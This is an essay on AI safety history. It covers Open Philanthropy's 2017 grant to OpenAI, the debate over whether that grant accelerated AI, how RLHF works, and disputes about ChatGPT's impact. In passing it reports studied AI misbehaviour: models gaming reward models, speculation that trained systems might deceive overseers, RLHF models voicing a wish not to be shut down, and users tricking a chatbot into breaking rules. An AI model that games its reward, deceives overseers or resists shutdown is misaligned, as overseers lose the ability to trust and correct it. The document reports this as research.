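Open Philanthropy did not discuss acceleration in its published reasoning, although it described most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing the state of the art. In terms of the invented example in the background section, it explained the benefit *B* at some length but made no public estimate of *a*, the number of months by which the grant might bring AGI forward. It may have considered this privately, and it said that communicating its full thinking on the size of the grant would be prohibitively difficult.

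The same gap affects the plan for reviewing the grant. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or changes in its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leaders, and how well the two organisations agreed about risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, and/or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

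Writing down a test in advance was sensible, and few funders do it, but this one would have been hard to fail. Because of the "and/or", OpenAI could pass while doing harm, as long as Karnofsky seemed to be improving it. Karnofsky himself would be among those judging his influence, and most of the evidence would come from confidential board meetings. The test had no threshold and included no question directly about whether the money had sped anything up.

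### Hoffman's argument and the replies

The blogger Ben Hoffman, a former housemate of Christiano's, supplied the missing discussion within weeks. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* he considered two possibilities and argued that OpenAI did harm in both. If OpenAI and DeepMind were doing research that could lead to superintelligence, his argument had four premises:

1. Past some threshold, AI may improve itself faster than people can keep up, which would leave only one chance to align it.
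2. Aligning an AI is harder than making it powerful, so a team that hurries is more likely to get safety wrong.
3. DeepMind used to have a comfortable lead, and could have afforded to stop and check its work.
4. OpenAI had become a credible close competitor, and by publishing its results it was helping to create others, some of whom might care less about safety.

It follows that DeepMind had become more dangerous than before, however dangerous it had been to begin with.

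Hoffman thought it more likely that the two laboratories' research had little to do with superintelligence, in which case OpenAI would do harm as a distraction. People would mistake it for the main safety organisation, and money and talent would go there instead of to organisations like MIRI that worked on the long-term problem. Open Philanthropy had just granted OpenAI more than it had recently given MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. OpenAI would also take up Karnofsky's time.

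He didn't accuse anyone at OpenAI of bad faith, and he thought his opinion might change a lot as he learned more. But he reported that none of the many people he had talked to in the AI risk community would say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as originally conceived was a good idea.

One commenter on the post said that the third and fourth premises were factually wrong. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups older than OpenAI, so the commenter thought it made little sense to speak of a race between two laboratories. Another, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was starting but thought OpenAI's part in it was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol and, he said, alarmed governments in Asia. Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind, and added that Open Philanthropy seemed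 to have made the same mistake.

The commenter's last remark was right in 2017, when OpenAI had about 60 researchers and engineers and was one of at least half a dozen serious groups. But Open Philanthropy could not easily use this reply, because it had justified the grant by saying that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important. If OpenAI did become that important, speeding it up would matter too, whereas a board seat at just one group among many would be worth much less. One can still defend the grant by arguing that Karnofsky's influence would outweigh the acceleration, but that requires estimating both.

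Christiano, who stressed that he was speaking only for himself, made the most careful defence. He agreed that adding another group generally makes coordination harder, but thought it nearly as plausible that a sufficiently well-intentioned group would help. He asked whether someone in Musk's position, who believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively, would leave AI to them because another competitor makes things worse, all else being equal. He thought the real disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well. He considered the effect of openness small, because future research would depend more on hardware and skilled people than on access to the results of 2017. He also admitted that OpenAI was not investing much in alignment at the time.

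This makes the argument depend on character and incentives, which outsiders had few ways to judge in 2017. The same reasoning had led to OpenAI.

Other defenders thought that safety needed the prestige of capabilities research. Jeffrey Ladish wrote that whoever eventually built AGI would have to take safety research seriously, and that MIRI could never persuade machine learning researchers as well as a laboratory that had made real advances. That influence worried Sarah Constantin, who expected the grant to convince technical people that safety was an ordinary branch of machine learning, which they could take up without harming their careers. She thought the hard part would require entirely new fields of mathematics or computer science.

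Constantin also wrote that from the outside the grant "looks like nepotism". She later explained that she did not object to finding a candidate through friends, but wanted an impersonal standard for evaluating it, and Open Philanthropy had published no comparison of OpenAI with other people working on safety. She argued that a funder that pays for influence behind closed doors can't tell the public much about what it achieved. A commenter called Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed being a friend of Dario Amodei, replied that the other major laboratories were companies or government bodies and could not accept donations. Hoffman cared less about the personal ties than about a policy of giving money to whoever already has the most in order to influence them.

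### Foresight and hindsight

The objections to the grant's reasoning hold up best, because they relied only on what Open Philanthropy had published. Anyone could see in 2017 that the money was unrestricted, that most of OpenAI's work was on capabilities, that the advisers had ties to the recipient, and that nobody had publicly estimated the acceleration. Constantin's complaint about accountability also relied on what was known at the time.

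The warning about a race with DeepMind benefits more from hindsight. Hoffman's fourth premise looks prescient because OpenAI later became one of the leading laboratories, but in 2017 it was a guess about a small organisation. The possibility he thought most likely, that neither laboratory was working on anything relevant to superintelligence, now looks wrong. Many people now share his conclusion, but he thought a different argument for it was probably the right one. He therefore deserves some credit for the warning, though less than the title of his post suggests.

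Neither Alexander nor Hoffman predicted that the nonprofit would create a for-profit company and take billions from Microsoft. OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit structure by late 2017, but anyone who forecast the Microsoft deal when Open Philanthropy announced its grant in March 2017 would have been guessing, so it would be unfair to blame Open Philanthropy for missing it. A better criticism is that Open Philanthropy's plan depended on a board seat, yet it did not publicly explain what would happen if the board lost control.

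### What the $30 million changed

People at the time compared the grant with the $1 billion pledge, which made it look like 3 percent of OpenAI's funds. In a follow-up post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman reasoned that if the money was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been giving the seat in exchange for something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

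But most of the billion never arrived. According to OpenAI's later account, Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and Musk told them to announce a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless", promising to cover whatever others didn't provide. Musk has testified that he gave about $38 million, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. OpenAI's tax filings, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects, give a better idea of what $10 million a year meant:

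| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |

One annual instalment equalled 35 percent of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and 19 percent in 2018. If the first instalment arrived in 2017, OpenAI would have run a deficit of about $2.9 million that year without it, unless it had found other funding or spent less. The full $30 million was 23 percent of the contributions the nonprofit reported from 2016 to 2019. Hoffman may still have been right that the endorsement was valuable, but the money was also substantial.

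Years later, someone on the EA Forum asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its influence on OpenAI's board. Moskovitz answered, and also corrected what he saw as a misunderstanding about the grant. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised money from investors before 2019. Alternatively, the original donors might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's participation had slowed things down, and was very sceptical that it had sped them up.

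His claim about the founding is surely correct, since OpenAI had been operating for more than a year before the grant was announced. But the grant may still have accelerated OpenAI. A commenter replied that the important question was whether, without the $30 million, OpenAI would have become impressive enough to win $1 billion from Microsoft before its money ran out. He compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. More money buys more draws, though he conceded that $30 million would add little if OpenAI had access to far more money.

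In the urn example, the grant's effect depends on how much of the pledged money OpenAI could use. If it could draw on $1 billion, losing the $30 million grant would lower its chance of at least one breakthrough by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If it had only the roughly $130 million that it received by 2019, losing the grant would lower the chance from 73 percent to 63 percent. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases explains a good part of the disagreement.

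Moskovitz rejected the analogy. His experience on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, led him to think that investors would pay for a good story and smaller milestones along the way, so OpenAI would only have needed to raise enough to replace the grant. He also noted that OpenAI could in theory have asked its original funders for up to $1 billion.

Altman testified in 2026 that Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, had ended his donations of $5 million a quarter after the founders refused him control of the planned for-profit company, which left OpenAI close to running out of cash (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge Today's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026), which names Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, among the major donors.

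These facts weaken Moskovitz's appeal to the pledge, though they also show that OpenAI could find emergency funding. I think OpenAI would probably have survived without the grant, but with somewhat less money or by taking on investors somewhat earlier. The $30 million covered about seven months of OpenAI's spending at its 2018 rate. The grant's effect on AI progress as a whole must have been smaller than its effect on OpenAI, because other laboratories would have carried on. The direction of that effect is uncertain, because OpenAI might have grown faster if it had become a for-profit company earlier.

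Even a small acceleration could outweigh the benefits if Karnofsky achieved nothing on the board. According to Moskovitz, Karnofsky made room for questions of safety and governance and urged OpenAI's other leaders to consider them. Moskovitz added that any one board member's effect is generally hard to establish, and that he wasn't sure how much anyone could legally share.

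## 2017 to 2022: How RLHF went from safety research to product

In June 2017, three months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant, OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), a paper on using people's judgments to train AI systems in simulated robotics and video games. Amodei and Legg were among the authors, so the two laboratories were cooperating on safety at about the time Hoffman was warning of a race between them. Over the next five years, researchers applied the method to language models, and OpenAI then used it in products for paying customers.

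Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg. With a simple formula that roughly captures the goal, the system often learns to earn a high reward without doing what the person wanted. Christiano and colleagues traced recent worries about misaligned AI, including Bostrom's, to this difficulty. They proposed having the system learn the reward from people.

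### How RLHF works

The version for language models starts with a model that has learned to predict text. Usually it has also had supervised fine-tuning, which means training it to imitate example answers. Three steps follow:

1. People compare outputs. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a paid labeller picks the better one. Researchers ask for comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent marks out of ten.
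2. Researchers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second network that reads a request and an answer and produces a single number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer.
3. The main model trains against the reward model. It answers a great many requests, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so tens of thousands of human judgments can guide millions of attempts.

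The second step needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model predicted a labeller's choice. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the simplest form:

loss = −ln σ( *r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) )

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

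Suppose someone asks for a summary of a letter from their landlord. Answer A reads well but gets the date of the rent increase wrong. Answer B is plainer and correct. Early in training, the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 means the model predicts a 69 percent chance that the labeller will choose A and a 31 percent chance that she will choose B. She chooses B, so the loss is 1.17, compared with 0.37 if she had chosen A. Training then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss. If the scores moved to 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, the predicted probability of B would rise to 45 percent and the loss would fall to 0.80.

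Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns features that predict the labellers' choices. One such feature is whether a summary gets dates right, but the model may also learn shortcuts. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers edited summaries to improve them. When the improved version was shorter than the original, other people preferred it 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time, because it had learned to favour longer summaries.

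The main model will exploit such errors in the third step, since it earns more by finding answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

total = *r* − *β* × ln( probability of the answer now / probability at the start )

The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. In the landlord example, suppose the trained reward model gives 2.0 to a short, correct summary and 2.5 to one padded with long passages from the letter. The starting model would almost never write the padded one.

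| Answer | Reward model's score | Probability compared with the start | Total if *β* = 0.1 | Total if *β* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.0 | 20 times higher | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| Padded | 2.5 | 1,000,000 times higher | 1.12 | 2.22 |

The correct answer scores higher under the stronger penalty, but under the weaker one the padded answer does, and training pushes the main model towards it. Whoever chooses *β* is therefore deciding how far to trust the reward model.

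### Why safety researchers wanted it

Paul Christiano set out his reasons for working on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wrote it after ChatGPT's release, when people were blaming him, but the earlier papers give several of the same reasons. Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate what it does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected the simple version to run into trouble because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate, and because a capable system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

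Christiano built the method anyway because he wanted to work on the remedies. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in how it might fail later. The remedies were attempts to supervise a system whose work people can't check unaided, and a laboratory also had to be able to train a model on human feedback before it could try any of them. In iterated amplification, Christiano's own proposal, a person supervises an AI with help from other AIs that handle parts of the task. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving championed at OpenAI, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, Jan Leike's proposal, AI assistants help people evaluate the next system.

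RLHF also let researchers test their arguments. Christiano thought they would learn more about how a system might deceive its overseers by building and studying one than by speculating. Researchers also need a working baseline to show that a new method is better. Stiennon and colleagues gave another reason to prefer feedback to imitation. A car that imitates human drivers will copy their mistakes, so it may be much less safe than one that learns what people want from a driver.

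On this reasoning, most of the benefit would come from later research. In terms of the invented example in the background section, RLHF by itself contributed little to *B*, the risk removed, because its advocates doubted that it would control a system much smarter than people. Developing RLHF early was worthwhile only if the remedies followed soon, and Christiano later conceded that they mostly did not. He had expected experiments with debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He thought this was the best argument against the work's value, since researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked at smaller scale.

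### From backflips to summaries

In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The system never got past the first level of Qbert, but it beat ordinary reinforcement learning at a driving game because people rewarded every bit of progress towards overtaking. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by judging 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour. They estimated that a typical Atari game cost about $36 in human labour and $25 in computing.

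The paper also reported a worrying failure that occurred when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. One system learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. It had maximised a reward model that captured only part of the goal.

Christiano tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the result didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was more convinced that language was the right place to study alignment, and in 2018 he started a larger team. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reported the team's first results. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 could continue a story in a vividly descriptive style, and labellers preferred its text to the original model's 86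 percent of the time.

The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 human judgments, labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Copying rarely introduces a false statement, and a labeller in a hurry can check it easily. Labellers were even happier with a program that simply copied the first three sentences. The researchers wanted good summaries but had unknowingly rewarded ones that were easy to approve. The stakes were low, but safety researchers worried about this kind of failure in more powerful systems.

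In another, more alarming mishap at OpenAI, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the drift penalty, so the model still wrote fluent English but was trained to produce the opposite of what people wanted. OpenAI had told labellers to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished.

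Ziegler and colleagues openly described human feedback for language as important "both from a capability and safety perspective", and explained that supervised training alone could not correct some of a model's mistakes. The project also became an argument for larger models. Ngo, in *What just happened?*, quotes Amodei telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI and Irving supported it.

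Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. For the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues first addressed the labelling problem by training their labellers, answering questions in a shared chat room and checking the work regularly. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and this time the results held up much better. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a supervised model ten times larger, the figure was 43 percent. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, but people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model about 65 percent of the time after the researchers adjusted for length.

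They also measured what happens when a model optimises too hard, by training a series of models with weaker and weaker drift penalties and asking people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first. With further optimisation, people liked them less even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Safety researchers had until then discussed this problem mostly in theory.

### The assistants of 2021 and 2022

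Christiano says his team polished the summarisation work until it seemed ready for production. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Leike took over. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on the summaries, led the effort to apply the method to OpenAI's products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, a family of models called InstructGPT.

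OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that was good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story ideas, whereas InstructGPT wrote the story. To train InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 requests, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and ranked answers to 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave the reward model 6 to 36 pairs to learn from.

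Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the source, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But it was no less biased than GPT-3, and it was more toxic when told to be. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

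OpenAI's researchers presented InstructGPT as alignment research and gave a new argument for it. If a safety method makes a model worse at other things, developers may refuse to use it. The paper calls this loss an "alignment tax." InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Competing companies will adopt a safety method only if it takes little computing and does little harm to performance. But a method that meets those conditions and makes customers happier also improves the product, so the argument for RLHF's low alignment tax was nearly the same as an argument that it would advance commercial AI capabilities.

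The paper's most famous result is that labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. People later cited this as evidence that supervised fine-tuning could not have replaced RLHF, so it matters which GPT-3 the small model beat. It was the plain version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The paper's opening chart is easy to misread on this point because it scores every model by how often labellers preferred it to the 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning. Ngo, citing that chart, describes the defeated model as the supervised one, but it is GPT-3 in both the abstract and the chart's caption.

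The famous comparison therefore shows that training a model to follow instructions can help more than making it a hundred times larger, but not that the training has to be RLHF. The paper's comparison of two 175-billion-parameter models is better evidence on that point, since labellers preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one about 73 percent of the time. In the 2020 work on summaries, a small RLHF model did outdo a larger supervised one, though on only one task and with only a tenfold difference in size.

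Neither study compared RLHF with supervised learning on an equal amount of human data. InstructGPT's RLHF model was trained on both example answers and rankings, while the supervised model was trained only on the answers. Stiennon and colleagues said they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries. RLHF clearly beat the supervised training that OpenAI did, but the papers don't show how much of the gap more examples would have closed.

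John Schulman's group at OpenAI was also building an assistant. In December 2021 it published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited sources. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. Ngo, who was then at OpenAI, remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Ngo says that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and that a researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

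In December 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed using general-purpose assistants as a testbed for alignment and said these assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues adopted a similar standard. In April 2022, Anthropic researchers described training such an assistant with RLHF and updating it with new feedback about once a week. They found that for large models the training improved scores on almost all the standard language tests they tried, rather than imposing an alignment tax.

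DeepMind followed in September 2022 with Sparrow, a chatbot trained on people's preferences and on their judgments of whether it had broken any of 23 rules. People who tried to trick it into breaking a rule succeeded 8 percent of the time. So two months before ChatGPT's release, all three companies had trained chat assistants on human feedback, and all three described the work as making AI safer.

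### Doubts before ChatGPT

The people developing RLHF published much of the early criticism of it. They reported the copied sentences, the reversed reward and the over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues also warned that someone could use the method to make a model more manipulative and that it might put people out of work, but they did not list a faster race to AGI among the dangers.

Yudkowsky, who had despaired of OpenAI years earlier, praised the 2020 summarisation paper when it came out as a rare piece of research directly relevant to real alignment problems. He was impressed that the researchers had trained a reward model on human preferences and then measured how hard they could optimise against it before the results got worse. His praise for this study of how the method fails was not an endorsement of RLHF as a product. But he was among the people most inclined to see danger in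 OpenAI's work, so he would probably have mentioned the commercial risk if it had been obvious in 2020.

Commenting on Christiano's 2023 post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled having argued for two years that RLHF was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks". That would date his objection to about the start of 2021, after the summarisation paper and before InstructGPT. He wrote the comment after ChatGPT had made him look right, and he acknowledged that he might have some details wrong, though he said that part of the argument had taken place online.

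Hendrycks and Mazeika published a version of the objection in 2022. Other critics that year thought RLHF taught models shallow preferences and left room for deception, so it increased capabilities without providing much safety. Even some defenders of the original work had come to think that safety researchers should stop refining plain RLHF and move on to the methods it was meant to support.

As Habryka remembers it, Christiano answered at the time that RLHF was unlikely to matter much commercially. He reasoned that if it removed an important obstacle to selling language models, more people who cared about capabilities would already have been working on it. This reasoning suits a mature industry, but few companies were selling language models in 2021, and RLHF had only just begun to work well on text. By March 2022 there was also direct evidence against his conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues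 wrote that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

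## 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT and the dispute over RLHF's effects

OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free public website on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and said they could not recall a consumer app growing faster in their 20 years of following the internet. Christiano and Habryka had already disagreed about whether RLHF would matter commercially, and ChatGPT gave them a concrete case to debate.

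John Schulman, who led ChatGPT's development, described the work in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. After WebGPT, his team wanted an assistant that could handle follow-up questions. They built it on GPT-3.5, a stronger successor to GPT-3 that had finished training at the start of 2022, and tested it with friends and family. GPT-4 finished training that August, and people at OpenAI were so excited by its first results that they forgot about chat for a while. Later the team combined its conversations with the data from OpenAI's instruction-following models. Chat was easier to teach than instruction-following, because labellers knew intuitively how a helpful robot should behave. Around 30 examples were enough to stop the model claiming it had sent an email or called an Uber.

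ChatGPT had a better underlying model than the GPT-3 of 2020. Unlike GPT-3, it was trained on conversations and with RLHF, had a simple interface and was free. The dispute was about how much of its success came from RLHF rather than the other changes.

### Christiano's defence

About eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He explained why he had worked on RLHF and responded to the main criticisms of that work.

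He rejected the charge that RLHF brings dangerous systems closer by making AI more profitable, saying that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought that the more it mattered, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. He also argued that because safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, people should expect their accidental contributions to be small unless the details of a case show otherwise. One commenter objected that most machine learning researchers make local improvements and give little thought to AGI. If so, a few people at a leading laboratory could have an effect far greater than their share of the field.

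Christiano also thought it unwise in principle to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. The analogy is a little unfair to his critics, most of whom wanted safety researchers to work on something else, not to withhold a finished improvement. Christiano added that avoiding RLHF would build up an overhang.

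Other critics said RLHF hides problems, because a model learns to avoid what looks bad and may keep doing bad things that look fine. Christiano answered that researchers could still train models without RLHF. He said they could also train a model with a deliberately weak overseer and check the results with a stronger one, which would produce realistic examples of the failures they wanted to study. He didn't think leaving superficial problems visible would push companies into deep solutions, because they would find other superficial fixes.

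He was less certain about whether RLHF is more dangerous than imitation. In the comments he granted that a model that imitates people won't deliberately do what those people wouldn't, while a model seeking reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. But he suspected that the difference in danger would be small if the two models were equally useful. Critics cited an Anthropic study in which RLHF models expressed a wish not to be shut down. Another commenter pointed out that the same study found much the same behaviour in large models without RLHF.

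The objection Christiano took most seriously was that training AI on human evaluations can never produce a safe powerful system. If that were true, most of the benefits he claimed would disappear. He thought existing arguments showed that a powerful system trained this way might well learn to deceive its overseers, but could not justify putting the chance at 90 percent rather than 50.

Long after publishing the post, he added a footnote with numbers he called wild guesses. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not the top ten. He might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days.

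### Ten billion dollars

Habryka replied that he was "very confused" to see the claim about the bottom line so soon after ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF, which he called the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

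Christiano pointed out that this last claim was wrong, because GPT-3.5 was a much better model than GPT-3. In his view, ChatGPT took off because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to try, and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the models' progress anyway by the time GPT-4 came out. He accepted that someone could reasonably call the release of ChatGPT "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but not a net addition of $10 billion.

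He also accused Habryka of a kind of double counting. Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the earlier models and the existence of OpenAI all affected how much people spent on AI. If each had as large an effect as Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the spending they are meant to explain. A commenter noted that the total would be smaller than this suggests, because independent effects can partly cancel out. A hundred causes, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, would typically move the total by about $100 billion, not $1 trillion.

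Christiano asked how large Habryka thought total AI investment was. Habryka estimated $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total varied by about half from year to year and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that. He thought this share was about right for the most successful AI product so far.

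Much of the disagreement went away once the total was stated. Ten billion dollars is 5 percent of $200 billion and 2 percent of $500 billion, and Christiano said he was probably happy to accept an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money came in only one year. His guess for the whole ChatGPT release, including effects other than investment, was one to four weeks.

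Habryka thought this money would do more harm than most, because much of it would go directly towards AGI rather than ordinary applications. He guessed that it counted three to five times as much as other AI investment. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse, and his own total was 8 to 16 weeks.

In the table, we apply his multiplier to Christiano's figure, a calculation neither of them made. The last column halves each estimate because Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

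| Estimate | Whole effect of ChatGPT | RLHF's part, at half |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for 2 to 5 percent more investment | 1 to 2 weeks | 0.5 to 1 week |
| The same, counted three to five times | 3 to 10 weeks | 1.5 to 5 weeks |
| Christiano, for the whole release | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.5 to 2 weeks |
| Habryka, for everything | 8 to 16 weeks | 4 to 8 weeks |

The multiplier closes most of the gap between Habryka and Christiano. The rest comes from Habryka's worry about the race, which neither tried to calculate. Christiano would also object to the last column, because he thought RLHF's share was well below half.

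All of this depends on a total that Habryka estimated from memory. One commenter calculated that if each of four large technology companies spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, when their workforces numbered 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought it more likely that the four spent $50 billion between them. Adding the $100 billion that Habryka allowed for startups gives $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's share to almost 7 percent. After seeing the UBS figures, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, to $15 billion, which is 3 to 7.5 percent of his original total. Neither change is large enough to raise an estimate of weeks to one of years.

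Habryka said he worried at least as much about the number of companies in the race as about timing, so weeks may be the wrong measure. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading labs at the time, and that regulation would be harder once both were committed to AI. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford but smaller competitors can't, and that a sudden run of AI breakthroughs might alarm the public into supporting regulation. Christiano agreed that new entrants were probably more important than the dates.

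### Would supervised fine-tuning have done as well?

Habryka and Christiano both saw the question of why earlier chatbots had failed as central to the dispute. Habryka thought that controversial statements had caused those failures, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over chatbots, especially over whether they make such statements. Christiano thought that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

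OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both built on GPT-3.5, allowed a nearly fair comparison of supervised fine-tuning with RLHF. OpenAI trained 002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written and on model outputs that labellers had scored 7 out of 7, and it trained 003 with RLHF. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested both on nine kinds of language task, such as finding the names in a text, in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. The RLHF model did about as well as the supervised one on most tasks, but worse at judging whether a review was favourable and whether two sentences meant the same thing. The researchers concluded that RLHF makes answers more human-like but does little for the underlying ability.

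Sorting film reviews is not a main use of chatbots, however, and one commenter argued that scores on such tame questions reveal little about how much money a model will make once hostile users get hold of it. One user who worked with OpenAI's models most days had noticed a great improvement with 002 and a much less clear one with 003. Another, who had tested 002's abilities in conversation, was unimpressed and thought ChatGPT was plainly better on the day it came out. A LessWrong writer called Janus blamed RLHF for 002's tendency to give almost the same answer again and again, but OpenAI later revealed that this model had only had supervised training.

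Text-davinci-002 learned partly from outputs that people had rated, so its training wasn't pure imitation, and some researchers would call it a simple form of reinforcement learning. Developers had been able to use the model since at least March 2022 without setting off a boom, which could be because it lacked RLHF or because it lacked a chat window. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only days before ChatGPT, so RLHF and the chat window reached the public almost together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

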